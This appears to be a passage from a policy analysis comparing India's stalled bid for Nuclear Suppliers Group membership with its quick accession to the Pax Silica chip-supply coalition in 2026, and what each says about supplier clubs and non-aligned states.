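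Batool also calls membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty a prerequisite for joining, which Hibbs explains is not quite right. The group publishes "factors" that it considers, including adherence to that treaty or an equivalent one, but has never declared any of them mandatory. It can therefore admit or refuse India without saying which considerations were decisive.

Hibbs recommended turning the factors into benchmarks. An applicant that couldn't meet one might offer a different commitment of similar value, and the members would judge whether it was enough. He feared that a decision made for India alone would encourage members to trade their support for bilateral favours. He also feared it would deepen distrust among treaty members without nuclear weapons, some of whom had objected to the 2008 exemption at the review conferences of 2010 and 2015.

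India's interests have changed more clearly than its view of the principle behind supplier regimes. It passed an export control law in 2005 and follows the group's lists, so its behaviour as an exporter has changed. This matters because India can enrich uranium and could otherwise have become an alternative supplier for buyers whom the group refuses. But India still rejects the treaty that all 48 members have joined, and it is asking them to overlook this. A government that accepted the group's principle would presumably also accept general membership criteria, even ones it might fail.

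The exemption won the suppliers India's cooperation, but it gave states outside the group a better reason to call them discriminatory. Admitting India could strengthen this charge, since India would then be able to veto Pakistan's application.

### India joins Pax Silica

India joined Pax Silica, the chip suppliers' nearest equivalent to a club, much more quickly. It signed the declaration at an AI summit in Delhi on 20 February 2026, about two months after the launch. It and nine other countries also signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

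Pax Silica is not based on a non-proliferation treaty, so India did not need an exemption, and China has no veto over membership. The announced reasons for admitting India concerned what it could contribute. Business Today's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports that the American ambassador, Sergio Gor, cited India's engineers and its progress in processing critical minerals. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister for electronics, expected the country's chip industry to benefit and said that ten plants were established or on the way.

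Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, said at the ceremony that the signatories were refusing "weaponised dependency". India has experienced such dependency as a buyer, because the United States stopped supplying fuel for its Tarapur nuclear power station after the 1974 nuclear test. *Pax Silica membership positions India at the heart* (Singal, 2026) reports that analysts compared the group's logic to OPEC's. One consultant, Pareekh Jain, described its purpose as keeping the United States and its partners dominant in technology, and on that view India has moved from the buyers' side to the sellers'.

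That overstates what India received. The declaration doesn't guarantee India any chips or give it a vote on American licences. Membership also can't fully explain why India is not on the five-country list of November 2026, since Singapore is a member too.

India's admission probably makes a joint non-aligned campaign against the chip controls less likely, because a large and technically capable member of the movement now has something to lose by leading one. The admission does little for the states still outside. Gor's reasons for wanting India are good but specific to India, so a country with fewer engineers and no minerals to process can't learn from them how to become trusted.
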